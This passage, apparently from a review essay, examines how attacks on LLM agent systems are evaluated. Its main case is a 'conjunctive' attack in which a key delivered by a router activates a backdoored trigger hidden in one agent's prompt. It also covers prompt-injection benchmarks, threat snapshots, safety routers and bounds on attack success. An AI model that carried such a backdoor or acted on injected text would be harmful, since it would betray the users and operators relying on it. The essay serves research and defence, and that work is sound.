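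The attack is possible in a real system only if three things are true. A language model must behave normally when given either half of the attack alone and misbehave when given both. The system must deliver the key to the altered agent. And an attacker must be able to alter that agent's prompt undetected.

The experiments test the first condition directly, on five models, and mostly support it. But some of the published template-only rates are high, and outsiders can't check that the withheld texts look harmless. The second condition needs no experiment in a system with one account agent, because a working router will deliver the key anyway. The third is an assumption, but it is plausible when suppliers run their agents on their own machines.

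So the defence works for the attack as a whole, but not for the paper's conclusions about routing. Arif and colleagues write that even modest increases in routing bias "dramatically amplify attack success" and that the bias is itself an attack surface. In their simulation, the amplification follows from the formula. If no harmless-looking key could influence a real router, the attack would still exist as a password-activated backdoor in one agent's prompt, but the optimised routing would contribute nothing.

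They also reply to the criticism that their system is artificial by pointing out that it shares four features with AgentBench, an earlier benchmark: a deterministic split into tasks, random assignment to agents, agents with different descriptions, and unequal privileges. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from how agent systems are composed, not from the synthetic environment. But a system can have all four features and a ρ of 0.01, so the resemblance doesn't show that the quantities in their system are realistic.

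### The case for simple models

In *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Even the "toy" problem of attacks that make small changes to images remains largely unsolved, and they consider the problems with language models harder to define, solve and evaluate. They see two good reasons to research attacks and want each paper to state which one applies. A paper that exposes a real security flaw can be useful even if its definitions are loose, provided the harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a formal, well-defined sub-problem, because researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope with the broader ones.

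*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reaches a similar conclusion. For instance, it recommends that benchmarks measure one type of harm at a time instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in a single score. It also accepts that not every paper has to address the whole problem.

The conjunctive paper is meant to serve both purposes but serves the second better. Because the router follows a known formula, readers can infer α and P_template from two success rates and predict a third. If the paper had used a commercial router of unknown design, readers could not have related the three rates to one another.

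It is hard to identify causes from large realistic benchmarks. In INFUSE, which covers 41,824 attack runs on long tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found that attack success was associated with run length and with where the injected text appeared. They don't claim that either is a cause, and they call for controlled experiments. Longer runs might give the injected text more opportunities to work, or difficult tasks might make runs longer and agents more error-prone. A simulation in which the experimenter sets the number of steps could separate these explanations.

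Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the field looks less tidy because it has finally turned from toy problems to real security. They partly accept this for prompt injection. They write that testing it rigorously requires a realistic environment with working tools, and that the better environments remain limited because adding tasks takes a lot of work.

### What real attackers do

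*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for realism. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which an attacker can use to find the small change to an input that will do the most damage. Apruzzese and colleagues, who come from both industry and universities, point to abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, and say that practitioners have therefore given defences against academic attacks a low priority. They call for precise threat models that account for the attacker's costs.

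Later work supports parts of this. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* checked the six most studied attacks against answers from 271 industrial practitioners. All six threat models applied in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available, and they tended to study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, where an outsider can't read the deployed model's gradients and isn't meant to be able to query it.

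*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics carried out some of these without malice. In other cases the attack wouldn't have achieved the attacker's goal, or ordinary security measures could have dealt with most of the risk.

One reply is that gradients only save the experimenter time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could use a similar strategy, trying random changes and keeping the best. Carlini and colleagues add that measuring robustness helps track progress in machine learning as well as stop actual attackers. In their view, when small changes reduce a model to guessing, this suggests that it makes decisions very differently from a person. Evidence about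 past attackers may also become outdated now that a language model can write and revise attacks for anyone who asks.

The conjunctive attack's use of gradients is fairly easy to defend. Arif and colleagues use them to choose a segment for the key and one of three positions for the template, but with three segments there are only nine combinations, so an attacker could try them all by hand. The attacker's access is harder to defend, because the attack requires someone who can edit a supplier's prompt and also get a key into a request. The paper doesn't estimate the resources this would take or compare it with simpler crimes open to the same person.

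Realistic tests can also reveal failures that simpler tests would miss. In INFUSE, safety classifiers designed for chat transferred poorly to malicious text embedded in an agent's working environment, a weakness that testing only chat messages would not have revealed. But a benchmark with real tools may still be simple in other ways. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* criticises five benchmarks. All five use ready-made attacks not designed for the particular task, and four rely mainly on yes-or-no checks such as string matching.

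An attack success rate measured on a realistic system also applies only to that system. When Nguyen and colleagues moved attacks to a new harness, most of the attacks failed, so an operator with different software would learn little from the original rate.

### Freezing an agent at one step

Some designs keep only part of the realism. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's run into separate calls to its language model. The model remembers nothing between calls, so each call depends only on the text the model receives, called its context. A tester can therefore recreate the context at one dangerous moment, insert an attack and score the output without building the rest of the agent. The paper calls such a moment a threat snapshot. Each snapshot specifies the agent and its state, the full context, the attacker's aim, where the attack enters and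 a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1.

Bazinska and colleagues' benchmark, b3, has ten agents at three levels of defence. The first level has a minimal prompt, the second has a stronger prompt and often a larger amount of ordinary data, and the third has the model judge the output. They turned the snapshots into a game to collect attacks. The 947 people they recruited produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded.

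The benchmark tests its 34 models on only 210 of these attacks, 21 for each agent. Bazinska and colleagues chose the attacks with the highest average scores on the seven models used in the game. Every model receives each attack five times at each level, which gives 3,150 outputs per model. The selected attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks released to the public. A model's score in b3 therefore describes its response to unusually good attacks and is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Selecting by the average over seven models also favours attacks that work on many models, so an attack that defeated a single model every time could easily have been excluded.

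Larger models were not consistently more secure than smaller ones. Reasoning before answering helped most models, except the very smallest. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran agents through whole tasks, likewise found that capability alone doesn't make a model robust. The two benchmarks simplify different things, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

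For the conjunctive attack, a snapshot would show the account agent's model with the key and template already in its context. It could measure P_template well but not P_route, because it begins after the key has arrived. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent gap for poisoned documents. A snapshot can show what such a document does to the model, but not how likely the agent is to retrieve it. They also leave the spread of attacks beyond one step to future work.

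They claim that single-step tests establish "a lower bound on system security" because a model that is weak in one step will be weak over several. The bound doesn't hold in general. Suppose an attack succeeds in half of all single-step trials. If the agent retrieves the poisoned document in 2% of runs, the system fails only 1% of the time. If the agent reads the document at ten separate steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success for the attack, the system fails 99.9% of the time, which makes it far less secure than the single-step result suggests.

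Bazinska and colleagues suggest modelling longer attacks as a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. This could extend to routing when the router is itself a language model. In the first snapshot, the tester would insert the key into an account segment and score whether the router picks the compromised agent. The second would test that agent. If the tester multiplies the two rates, the second snapshot has to be built from segments the router actually sent to that agent, or the product may be wrong.

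Another compromise is to keep the whole run and change only one thing. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on the same four AgentDojo suites and judged two attack surfaces by identical procedures. With this design, if the models' ranking differs between the surfaces, the scoring rules aren't the cause.

### When new requests differ from old ones

Evaluators also simplify when they split their data at random. They usually choose a system on one part and test it on the rest, and a random split makes the two parts similar. Bhatti and Vaddina measured what random splits hide in tests of safety routers, which choose a language model for each request to reduce harmful answers.

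A safety router is worth having only if it does less harm than sending everything to one good model. An operator has to choose that model using past requests. An evaluator can instead look at the test results and choose whichever model did best, which gives the router an opponent that no operator could have picked. Bhatti and Vaddina define the selection cost as

harm of the model chosen on training data − harm of the model chosen on test data.

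Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of past requests and model B to 12%, but a new kind of request raises these rates to 30% for A and 15% for B. An operator who picks A based on the past requests gets a harmful-answer rate 15 percentage points higher than B would have given. If the past and new requests had been random samples of the same mixture, the same model would usually have been best on both, and the difference between the chosen model and the better one would have been close to zero.

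Bhatti and Vaddina mainly used data from HELM Safety, a benchmark on which 44 models had answered 393 requests in seven categories. With random splits, the selection cost was 0.003 when choosing between two models and 0.030 when choosing among all 44. When they held out whole categories, so that the test requests were of a new kind, the cost rose to 0.045 for two models and 0.113 for all 44.

Whether the router appears to increase or reduce harm depends on which model it is compared with. Its rate of harmful answers was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of the best model chosen in hindsight, but 3.1 points lower than that of the model an operator would have chosen, a gap of 11.3 points between the two baselines. No router could have beaten the hindsight choice, because at least one of the 44 available models always gave no harmful answers on the held-out data.

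The size of the effect is uncertain. Bhatti and Vaddina found a large effect in only one of the seven collections of safety data they examined. Within HELM, the copyright category alone accounted for much of the difference between the two kinds of split. Using only one of the two judges reduced the effect for all 44 models from 0.113 to 0.012. On AgentDojo, where they held out whole task suites, the effect rose from at most 0.004 to about 0.028.

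The same precaution applies to an operator who estimates α and ρ for the travel assistant. Estimates from a random half of last month's requests will probably match those from the other half, but the operator also needs to know whether they hold for a new kind of request. The operator could leave out every request to transfer points, estimate both quantities from the remaining account requests, and check the estimates on the transfers.

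### Bounds for an unknown router

An operator who can't yet measure the router can still limit the possible success rates. Suppose tests of the account agent put P_template at 0.7, and P_route could be anything from 0.05 to 0.6. The attack success probability π must then satisfy

0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 ≤ π ≤ 0.42 = 0.6 × 0.7.

The limits don't show which value between them is most likely, so there is no reason to favor the midpoint. They also depend on the assumptions behind them. For example, the upper limit of 0.6 has to cover the best key the attacker may use, not just the keys the operator tried.

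The upper limit is twelve times the lower one. The uncertainty comes entirely from routing, so more tests of the account agent would not narrow the range. If the operator replayed 200 independent key-bearing segments through the router and 60 reached the agent, the 95% confidence interval for P_route would run from 0.24 to 0.37, and the range for π would shrink to 0.17 to 0.26.

When both factors are uncertain, the operator should usually start by measuring the one with the higher ratio of upper to lower limit. If P_route is between 0.05 and 0.6 and P_template is between 0.6 and 0.8, π is between 0.03 and 0.48. Finding that P_route is exactly 0.3 would narrow π to between 0.18 and 0.24, while finding that P_template is exactly 0.7 would only narrow it to between 0.035 and 0.42.

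If the account agent activates at most 2% of the time even when every key reaches it, the success rate for one attempt can't exceed 2% with any router. A snapshot test is most useful in this situation because it can establish that limit without simulating the rest of the system.

These limits apply to a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, the range of 0.035 to 0.42 becomes 30% to more than 99%.

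The calculation can also be wrong if routing and activation depend on each other and the 0.7 is an average over all key-bearing segments instead of only those that reach the agent.

For example, if the template always activates in simple segments and activates 40% of the time in complicated ones, and half of the segments are of each kind, the average activation rate is 70%. A router that delivered 5% of all segments, all of them complicated, would give a success rate of 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. A router that delivered 60%, including all the simple ones, would give 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 54%. Both results fall outside the range of 3.5% to 42%.

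If the tester knows only the average and nothing about how activation varies between segments, the limits for a given P_route are

max(0, P_route + 0.7 − 1) ≤ π ≤ min(P_route, 0.7).

For a P_route anywhere between 0.05 and 0.6, this allows success rates from 0 to 60%. Even if the operator measured P_route as exactly 0.6, the rate could be anything from 30% to 60%. To narrow the range further, the tester can run the account agent on the segments that the router actually delivers. The tester can also measure both factors separately for simple and complicated segments, multiply them within each group and average the results, which works as long as the router doesn't favour easier segments within a group.
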